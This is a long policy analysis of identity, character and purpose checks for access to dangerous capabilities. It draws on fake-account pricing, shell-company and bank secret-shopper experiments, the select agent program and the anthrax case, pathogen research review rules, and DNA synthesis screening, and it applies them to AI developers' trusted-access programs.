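The best evidence on the price of fake accounts concerns a much weaker check, the code that a website texts to confirm a phone number. The University of Cambridge's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge to receive such a code for a customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

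Over the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". Prices were much higher in Australia, at $3.24, and in Japan, at $4.93, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. Checking identity when someone buys a SIM card seems to raise the price of a fake account, although the index can't separate this effect from that of higher SIM card prices. Even the Japanese price would deter only someone who needs many accounts.

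Accounts that have passed a real identity check are also for sale. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertises some as having cleared China's real-name registration. The advertisement shows that sellers see a market for such accounts, though it does not prove that the accounts work.

A developer should judge an identity check mainly by how much it costs an attacker to get past it. If each attempt costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts succeeds, an approved account costs *c/p* on average. A forger who spends $50 per attempt and succeeds one time in 20 pays an average of $1,000 per account. The attacker will choose the cheapest option among forging an identity, stealing one, renting one and buying a finished account. If someone will lend a passport and a face for $300, a better forgery detector that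 raises the forger's cost from $1,000 to $10,000 adds no protection. Error rates for individual steps don't reveal this, because they cover only the route that was tested.

Whether a price is high enough to deter a buyer depends on what the account is worth to them. A charge of $300 would ruin a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts, but it would hardly matter to a state, or to an extortion gang that needs one account to attack a hospital. Having to recruit a lender could also deter a lone attacker, who may not know whom to ask or may be unwilling to create a witness. Market prices leave out this deterrence, so they probably understate how well a check works against amateurs.

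### Companies that hide their owners

An applicant can also apply through a company. A shell company has no real business, but it is a legal person that can sign contracts and hold accounts. Setting one up costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and can take days or even hours. Most shell companies serve legal purposes, such as holding property. They become dangerous when nobody can trace them to the beneficial owner.

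People who want to hide their ownership of a company usually use a nominee, a professional stand-in who serves as director on paper. One nominee may do this for hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them. Even a careful check of the nominee's passport is then useless, because it doesn't identify the owner.

Public registers have not reliably shown who owns a company. Britain let owners declare themselves without proof, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN from 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out American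 owners.

A company formed in Delaware can be genuine and registered without disclosing who owns it. The details Anthropic lists for business verification do not include the owner's name, so a front company with a cooperative nominee could supply all of them. Such a company would find it harder to produce evidence of past security work, which Anthropic requires for its higher tiers.

### Asking for an anonymous company

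International rules require the firms that set up shell companies to identify their customers. Around 2011, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether firms do this. *Global Shell Games* describes their 7,466 email approaches to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their taxes and liability and keep their business confidential. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need.

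The researchers assigned the customer profiles at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the profile. The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Others came from countries known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third group had nationalities that the researchers expected firms to associate with terrorism, such as Yemeni or Pakistani, and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Further versions cited the rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

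Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for certified photo ID, which the researchers interpreted the rules as requiring, and 22 percent asked for no identification at all. One firm told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could register the company anonymously "for an extra $25". Counting the firms that never answered, a customer outside the United States had to approach about 12 firms to find one that would sell an untraceable company. The number was 25 in tax havens and eight in rich countries. Among US firms that replied, 41.5 percent asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample.

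These are the international results for four of the profiles, as shares of all approaches:

| Customer profile | Approaches | No reply | Refused | Asked for no ID | Asked for some ID | Asked for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorist financing risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
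| Extra payment for confidentiality | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

The rules call for extra scrutiny of risky customers, but the experiment found almost none. Among the firms that replied, the share asking for certified ID was nearly the same for low-risk customers (34 percent), corruption risks (33 percent) and terrorism risks (37 percent). Firms did avoid some risky customers, leaving the terrorism profile unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk one.

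Most of the firms that never answered were not being cautious, since more than 90 percent of them also ignored a harmless follow-up from the researchers. Citing the international rules made no clear difference, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the main problem. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service reduced the share of approaches that led to an offer without ID from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, which is the study's best evidence that such checks can work.

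Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers that required no ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two pools of firms differed, so the decline may not be real, but compliance had not visibly improved after a decade of new ownership rules.

### The same test on banks

Banks have more to lose than small firms that sell companies, since regulators can fine them billions of dollars. For the second experiment, the researchers legally formed real companies, told the truth about their business and asked banks for accounts. According to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, they formed the low-risk companies in Australia and New Zealand. They formed others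 in tax havens such as the British Virgin Islands, in Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea to signal corruption, and in Pakistan to signal terrorist financing. In some emails, they also wrote that the owner insisted on secrecy.

The team approached about 5,000 banks up to three times each. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) count 15,563 approaches and 3,532 replies, a response rate of 22.7 percent. They coded a reply as compliant if the bank would open an account but required proof of the beneficial owner's identity. In about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport would have been enough.

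Banks refused Pakistani companies and secretive owners more often, and made them fewer offers both with and without an ID requirement. The banks responded to risk by turning customers away, and those that accepted a customer did not adjust their checks to the risk. They were less likely to set a proper ID requirement for companies from tax havens than for low-risk companies. Stating revenue of $30 million instead of $500,000 made no significant difference, so greed does not explain the results well.

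*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow "organizational scripts", fixed routines that leave employees little room to judge each customer. The size of the effect is open to some interpretation, since the 2021 draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", while the abstract of *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* calls them "moderately responsive", with small effects. The study recorded what banks said they would require, but a bank might investigate further once it had a full application. Still, the study is strong evidence that telling large organizations to scrutinize risky customers more closely does not make them do so.

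If large organizations are good at following routines, an AI developer should build the extra scrutiny into its routine checks. Anthropic and OpenAI partly do this by asking for more evidence when a customer wants more dangerous capabilities. An employee can apply such a rule without guessing which applicants are risky. But a suspicious applicant may face the same questions as an ordinary one who wants the same level of access.

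### Identity and intent

Even a perfect identity check cannot show what a customer plans to do. NIST excludes decisions about a person's suitability from its standard. A microbiologist who intends to release a pathogen would pass at IAL3 as easily as one working on a vaccine.

If something goes wrong, a confirmed identity still gives investigators a name. A provider can also compare a new applicant's face with the faces of everyone already enrolled to check whether a banned user has returned under another name. NIST allows up to one in every 1,000 of these searches to produce a false match, and forbids providers to reject anyone over a match without a manual review. At that rate, a developer with a million applicants could have to review 1,000 innocent people. The search would also miss a banned user who returned using someone else's face.

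To learn anything about a customer's intent before granting access, the developer has to use the customer's name to find other evidence, such as a criminal record, an employer's reference or published research.

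## Judging whether a person can be trusted

The US select agent program collects this kind of evidence about everyone who wants to handle dangerous pathogens. The FBI searches government records for facts that disqualify a person by law. For Tier 1 agents, such as anthrax and plague, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate mass harm, the laboratory must also judge whether the person is suitable and keep doing so for as long as they have access. AI developers do much less. They look at an applicant's professional record, but to assess character they mostly rely on the customer's own statement that it has done background checks.

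### The FBI's records check

When a registered laboratory wants to give a scientist access, the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group runs the security risk assessment, an electronic search of records. The group does not form an opinion of the scientist. It looks for any of nine facts. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a "restricted person" is someone who:

- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
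- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a past commitment to a mental institution, or a legal ruling of mental incapacity
- is a citizen of a country that the US government lists as a repeated sponsor of terrorism, without being a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government
- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
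- belongs to a terrorist organization or acts for one

Congress wrote the first version of this list in October 2001, three weeks after the first death from the anthrax letters, and added membership in a terrorist organization in 2004. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to 10 years.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Approvals last three years, so many of the 4,210 granted that year were renewals. The program refused 18 people, or roughly four for every 1,000 decisions. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs, one was under indictment and one had been ruled mentally incapacitated. Nobody was refused because of links to terrorists or a hostile government. Four people appealed, and all four lost. From 2015 to 2023, the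 program refused 10 to 30 people a year.

So few refusals could mean that few people would fail the check, or that those who know they would fail don't apply. The check treats applicants alike, and they can read the criteria beforehand and contest a mistake. But it finds only what some authority has already recorded, so a scientist who has threatened colleagues but never faced a charge would pass. AI developers also could not copy the check by themselves, because private companies cannot freely search the FBI's databases.

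### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins responsible, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. The FBI's records check did not exist yet, but Ivins did not need to evade any control, because handling anthrax was his job. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the spores to a flask that he had created and maintained.

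According to this account, Ivins was alone in the laboratory late at night in the days before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. His vaccine program was close to failure, and the attacks revived it. He often mailed packages under false names from distant post offices, and he had twice burgled houses of a sorority he was obsessed with. His emails from the months before the attacks described his worsening mental health. A few months after the attacks, he tested his workplace for anthrax without authorization, found it only in his own area, cleaned it up and did not report it. One of his therapists later wrote in court papers that he had a history of homicidal threats and plans going back to graduate school, and that an earlier psychiatrist had called him homicidal.

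Investigators took years to piece much of this together, so it matters how much Ivins's employer could have known in 2001. A federal judge asked the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of nine psychiatric and forensic specialists, what Ivins's mental health history could teach about preventing future attacks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The panel read his sealed psychiatric records and concluded that he should never have had access to anthrax. It found that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who pursued it, as Good Morning America reported. Ivins had left his illness off medical forms, and officials had not followed up, according to The Washington Times (2011). Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, said its members were also "very impressed with his capacity to 'wall-off'" the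 parts of his life from one another.

Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no defense lawyer tested the evidence at trial. The Justice Department says its scientists "conclusively" identified the flask as the source of the spores. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed that work in 2011. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask but said the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The council did not examine the other evidence, such as Ivins's hours in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt. The behavioral panel supported the FBI's conclusion, but it studied Ivins after he had died and the FBI had named him, and a troubled history looks more ominous to people who know the accusation.

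The case is a serious warning about vetting even if Ivins was innocent. His own psychiatrist reportedly thought he was homicidal, but nobody in charge of access knew this, and the Army let him work alone with anthrax. The FBI's check of nine facts would probably not have barred him, because the burglaries apparently led to no conviction and seeing a psychiatrist voluntarily does not count as being committed to an institution.

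### Judging suitability, before and after approval

In October 2012, acting on a 2010 executive order, the government created the Tier 1 category for the most dangerous agents. It required laboratories to assess people before giving them access to these agents and to monitor those people afterwards (Federal Register, 2012). In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organizations held Tier 1 agents.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* says suitability assessments should identify impostors who take a research job to steal a pathogen, honest employees whom someone coerces or manipulates, and employees who become dangerous after a "significant life changing event". The coerced or manipulated employees resemble bank staff whom criminals bribe.

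Before granting access, the laboratory makes what the Federal Select Agent Program calls a "whole person" assessment. It can confirm degrees and licenses, and look for lesser crimes and arrests that the FBI check leaves out. It can ask referees whether the applicant is honest and emotionally stable, has conflicting loyalties or might be open to coercion, and then interview the applicant about anything missing or odd. The program advises laboratories to weigh how serious an event was, how long ago it happened and how the applicant explains it, so someone who admits to an old arrest may be judged more favorably than someone who hides it.

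After approval, the laboratory must have a way for employees to report worrying behavior, both their own and their colleagues'. The program suggests yearly performance and health evaluations and periodic checks of criminal records. If one of the nine disqualifying facts turns up, the laboratory must end the person's access immediately. The program also recommends letting people opt out of Tier 1 work. This is sensible because an employee going through a divorce or depression is more likely to speak up if the result is a temporary change of duties rather than the end of a career.

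These rules address the right problem, but the government leaves most of their substance to each laboratory. The guidance presents nearly all of the evidence above as examples. The behavioral panel wanted employers to scrutinize medical records more thoroughly and to make consent to their release a condition of a security clearance, but the guidance treats health evaluations as optional. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, inspectors look, at a minimum, for a written description of the program and proof that the laboratory has enrolled and trained its staff. A laboratory could meet that minimum even if all its employees were too afraid to report a colleague.

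An AI developer would find even this much difficult, because it has no supervisor or coworkers working alongside a customer who would notice the customer starting to work strange hours. A company can watch its own staff, but a freelance security researcher has no employer to do this.

### Lessons from other insiders

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew ten lessons from cases in which organizations failed to prevent harm by their own staff. Managers mistakenly assume that a serious insider threat could arise only somewhere else, that a background check proves an employee can be trusted, that colleagues will read warning signs correctly, and that insiders never conspire. Organizations rely on a single protective measure, forget that insiders know how to work around protections, and take for granted that employees follow the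 rules. They also neglect morale and disgruntlement, overlook harm done without malice, and put so much effort into prevention that they have no plan for limiting the damage.

Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Fellow officers had heard him express sympathy for violent extremism, and the FBI knew he had been writing to Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric linked to al-Qaeda. But his superiors had given him favorable written evaluations and promoted him, so an investigator who consulted those files found nothing alarming. An AI developer that relies on an employer's reference could be misled in the same way, because a manager who wants a difficult employee to leave has a reason to write a favorable one.

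In the nuclear industry, insiders have stolen material and, in one case, detonated explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Fences and guards keep most outsiders away, so the thefts that still succeed tend to involve someone who is allowed in, even if nuclear workers are as honest as anyone else. If AI developers get better at blocking unvetted users, they should expect a larger share of the remaining misuse to come from approved accounts.

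The lesson about background checks applies most directly to trusted access programs. Anthropic asks applicants for a record of security work, which is good evidence of skill, but skill also makes a malicious insider more dangerous. Ivins was one of the country's leading anthrax specialists and would have been a strong applicant by the same standard.

### Few attackers among many applicants

If a developer investigated every applicant's character, even an accurate check would flag far more innocent people than guilty ones, because almost none of the applicants intend harm.

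In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), its review of lie detector tests for government employees, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the test is sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If examiners require stronger signs of deception before failing anyone, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the 10 spies pass.

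The same calculation works for an AI developer's applicants. In an invented example, 20 of 20,000 applicants mean harm, and a check catches 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. Nobody knows how many applicants to today's programs intend harm, and no one has shown that any check can recognize 80 percent of them.

| | Polygraph, sensitive setting | Polygraph, strict setting | AI applicants (illustration) |
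|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| People who mean harm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Caught | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Missed | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,598 | 39 | about 400 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | 99.5% | 95% | 96% |

The developer stops 16 attackers, approves four and refuses about 400 innocent people, so just under 4 percent of the people it flags mean harm. To raise that proportion to half, the developer would have to cut wrongful flags from 2 percent of innocent applicants to 0.08 percent, or one in 1,250. In general, if a share *b* of applicants mean harm, and the check flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of the others, the proportion of flagged people who mean harm is *bs/(bs + (1 − b)f)*.

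The check still has some value, because it lowers the share of people who mean harm from one in 1,000 among all applicants to about one in 4,900 among those approved. But the developer refuses 25 innocent people for each attacker it stops, so a flag is very weak evidence against any particular person. That would be far too many refusals if the attackers were spammers, but might be acceptable if they could start an epidemic.

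A developer can therefore treat a flag as a reason to check again before rejecting an applicant. If a second, equally accurate check examined only the 416 flagged applicants, it would flag about 13 of the 16 attackers again, but only eight of the 400 innocent people. Three more attackers would get through, making seven in all. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and if both rely on the same employer's reference, the second adds almost nothing.

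The anthrax investigation shows that the evidence against an innocent person can look convincing. Before the FBI settled on Ivins, it pursued Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. Hatfill had access to the same strain of anthrax and seemed to know how to spread it by mail. In 2001 he had also filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used to treat anthrax, which he was taking for a persistent infection. The Department of Justice eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. By then, investigators had looked into more than 1,000 people, over 400 of them in depth, to find a man who they believe acted alone, which is more effort than any developer could put into checking an applicant.

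Looking for a typical attacker would not help either. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that no member of the behavioral panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists. The warning signs in Ivins's case, such as depression, resentment at work and late nights in the laboratory, are common among people who never hurt anyone. If one in 10 of the 8,902 people approved for access to select agents had a life-changing event in a given year, their laboratories would have about 890 people to worry about.

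### Whether screening deters attackers

Defenders of screening can reply that this arithmetic counts only people who apply, so it misses any attackers the check deters. Such deterrence is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it.

The National Research Council considered this argument in its polygraph review and judged, from field reports and indirect evidence, that testing probably does discourage some security violations and some unsuitable applicants. It added that this effect depends on people's belief in the test, not on the test's accuracy. A developer could therefore deter some attackers with a mediocre check that looks hard to pass, at least until someone gets past it and tells others how.

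The select agent program's record is consistent with deterrence but doesn't confirm it. Few restricted persons apply, but that could also be because laboratories read the nine criteria and avoid putting such people forward. The Federal Select Agent Program knows of no illness or death among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. Biological attacks by scientists were extremely rare before then too, so two decades without one would be likely even if the checks deterred nobody. The shell company experiments are some evidence that enforcement changes behavior, since fewer US firms offered an anonymous company when the customer mentioned the tax authorities. But a determined attacker may not have a business to lose, as those firms did.

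The benefit also depends on which attackers the check deters. In the illustration, suppose it scares off 10 of the 20 attackers. If those 10 are a random half, two attackers get through instead of four. If the check would have caught all 10 anyway, four still get through. The second case may be closer to the truth, because amateurs who fear a background check are probably also the most likely to fail it.

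Screening may do more to deter people after they are approved, because it leaves a list of names. Once investigators had traced the anthrax to one flask, they could set aside most of their suspects and concentrate on the few people with access to it. An approved person who knows about the list has reason to expect questioning after an attack. This would not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or doesn't care about getting caught. The questioning may also come late, since investigators took about six years to identify the flask.

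## Judging whether the purpose is legitimate

A scientist with a confirmed identity and a clean record can still propose an experiment that is too dangerous to carry out. Reviewers of dual-use research therefore consider what the project could produce, whether the expected benefit justifies the risk, and how the laboratory would limit the danger. Companies that sell synthetic DNA must similarly decide whether a customer has a good reason to want a particular sequence.

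### From the scientist's proposal to the funder's decision

In the United States, review begins with the scientist who leads the project. Under the first rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC), this scientist compared the proposed research with a list of 15 pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus, and a list of seven effects an experiment might have, such as making a pathogen more harmful or helping it resist treatment. A project that matched both lists went to the university's review committee, which decided whether someone could readily misuse the results. If so, the committee and the funding agency agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, for example by changing the experiment or limiting what the scientists would publish. The agency could withhold funding if the plan was not good enough.

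The government has rewritten these rules several times:

| Policy | Research it covers | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policy, 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents | Federal agencies, for the projects they fund |
| DURC policy for institutions, 2014 | The same | The scientist's institution, then the funder |
| Framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens (P3CO), 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use pathogens that scientists have made more dangerous | A panel at the health department, which advises the funder |
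| Combined policy, 2024 | Both kinds of research, with a longer list of agents | The institution, then the funder, with a department review for the riskiest work |
| Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome with any biological agent | The institution, the funder and a new independent body |

The first policy appeared in March 2012, during a dispute about two finished experiments. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had partly funded the work. The scientists wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for, so their purpose was legitimate by any ordinary standard.

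In December 2011, a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the methods. The researchers revised their papers, and the following March the panel supported publishing both, although six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full in 2012. The altered viruses already existed when the panel considered the danger, so it could only try to limit who learned how to make them.

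Later rules therefore tried to catch such work before it received funding. In the autumn of 2014, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. Funding agencies had to refer a proposal to an HHS panel if it was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The term meant a pathogen that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, and that had been made more transmissible or more virulent.

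### Three reviews in five years

By January 2023, only three proposals had reached the P3CO panel, all referred by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. So few referrals could mean that hardly anyone proposed work that needed the panel's review, or that agencies failed to recognize it. The panel's recommendations also did not bind the funder.

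GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS could not tell which explanation was right. The department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could read the same proposal and reach different conclusions. GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for the phrase and tell the public more about how the reviews worked, including what expertise the reviewers had. GAO reported that HHS had done neither by December 2025, although federal departments had acted on 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made about pathogen research over the previous decade.

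The process also relied on scientists to flag their own projects. They know the experiment best, but they want the grant, and a referral means extra work and delay. A scientist could underestimate the danger in good faith or lie about it, and the university committee would not normally find out, because it examined only the projects that scientists brought to it.

Lists of pathogens are easy to apply, but they miss new threats. GAO cites the virus that causes COVID-19, which HHS had not put on the select agent list. Officials said that listing it would burden clinics and testing laboratories with inspections and reports during the pandemic, and the law lets HHS waive those duties for no more than 60 days in an emergency. The P3CO framework described the kinds of pathogens it covered instead of listing them, but it excluded pathogens as they occur in nature. A grant to study a dangerous natural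 virus therefore fell outside the framework unless the scientists planned to enhance the virus.

These policies were enforced through federal grants, so they barely reached privately funded laboratories. They also left much of the reviewing to people with a stake in the work. NIH funded the research and decided which proposals to refer, and university committee members work for the institution that receives the grant. Under GAO's test of good oversight, reviewers must be structurally separate from the people they oversee.

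Defenders of the system reply that counting referrals misses most of what review does. A scientist who expects hard questions may choose a weaker strain or drop an experiment before writing the proposal, and a committee can require changes without sending the project any further. GAO found that HHS agencies assess the pathogen and the planned safeguards, and can refuse to fund work whose risks the scientists cannot reduce. This makes the defense plausible, but outsiders can't check how often review changes anything. HHS tells other federal officials how many higher-risk projects it supports and how it limits their risks, but it does not share this information more widely.

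Reviewers would have a hard decision to make even if they saw every risky proposal. GAO found broad agreement that experiments of this kind can be dangerous and that they have taught scientists how pathogens infect people. But experts disagree about how much the experiments have contributed directly to vaccines or treatments. So a committee has to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a benefit that experts dispute.

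### The rules since 2025

President Trump signed an executive order to replace the 2024 policy on May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, until new rules were ready. It also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

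The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes resemble the seven in the old DURC policy, but the new policy applies to any biological agent. The government can fund a project that only might produce such an outcome if an independent body reviews and recommends it.

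Every lead scientist who applies for federal life science funding must now attest in writing whether the project could be of this kind, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If it could be, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts analyze the risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, they must also plan changes to the experiment that would prevent the dangerous outcome. The independent body then makes its recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Once the work starts, the committee must check at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. A scientist who finds that a project may have crossed into banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

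The policy makes it riskier to hide a project. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year, and a deliberately false one can cost up to five years of federal funding. At the maximum rate, someone who filed one false attestation a year would have a 58 percent chance of being audited at least once in three years. But the auditor would still have to recognize the danger from the documents.

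Other weaknesses partly remain. Committee members must not have conflicts of interest, but they can still work for the university that wants the grant. Universities with federal funding must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the government only encourages laboratories without federal funding to set up similar reviews. Stopping such research everywhere would take an act of Congress.

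Dropping the list of pathogens also made it harder to say what the policy covers. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This definition helps, but experts can disagree about what is trivial. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the HHS preparedness agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules.

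One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports his view and adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions suggest that a broad definition can stop fairly ordinary research. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

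### Sellers of synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002, scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis, showing that this technology was dual-use. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for DNA companies to use voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium commit to screening and make an estimated 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA.

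A careful seller of synthetic DNA screens both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, employees check who the customer is, where they work and whether their research plausibly requires this DNA. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarizes 2023 federal guidance, which says that sellers should verify that everyone who receives a sequence of concern is legitimate, and that everyone involved should keep records of transfers.

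The order gives these employees something specific to ask about. They can compare a request for a virus gene with the customer's publications, or ask to see the biosafety committee's approval of the project. But the customer check depends on the software, because nobody asks why a customer wants a sequence that the software doesn't recognize.

Sellers also lack an authority that could confirm whether a customer's purpose is legitimate. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a Senate committee that "there's no one to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate". A university's biosafety office could vouch for its own scientists, but a small company or a foreign institute may have no office that the seller knows how to assess.

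### The 1918 influenza test

In October 2023, Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested DNA providers with lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped the fragments. These included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Esvelt concluded in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the material was "surprisingly easy" to obtain, even from companies that check their customers' orders.

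The result is strong evidence that sequence screening worked badly in 2023, because nearly all the companies that had promised to screen also failed. It is weaker evidence about how well companies judge a customer's purpose, since most never noticed a reason to ask. It also does not show that a novice could have made the virus, which takes laboratory skills that placing an order does not require. The companies failed partly because none could see what the others were shipping, so none knew that the fragments together covered the virus.

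Esvelt did not put all the blame on the sellers, many of which were screening voluntarily and at their own expense. A company that turns away suspicious customers or delays their orders can lose business to one that does not. Much of the industry has therefore asked for a law that binds everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

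A test of customer screening would have to vary the customer, as the shell company experiments did, as well as the sequence. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned such a test for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes orders from customers with different attributes for sequences with different levels of risk. This design could show whether sellers ask harder questions of a customer with no obvious need for the DNA.

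### Rules for DNA sellers

The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5, 2026, to replace a 2024 framework. Under the old framework, sellers could choose any screening software they judged good enough, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained, and they largely certified their own compliance. NIST will now set screening standards and verify the companies or tools that do the screening, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A seller that wants to be on the government's list must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through a verified screener, carry out KYC checks, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

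The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Checking at the machine is useful because the manufacturer cannot see how it is used after the sale. But the policy does not cover machines that laboratories already own, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

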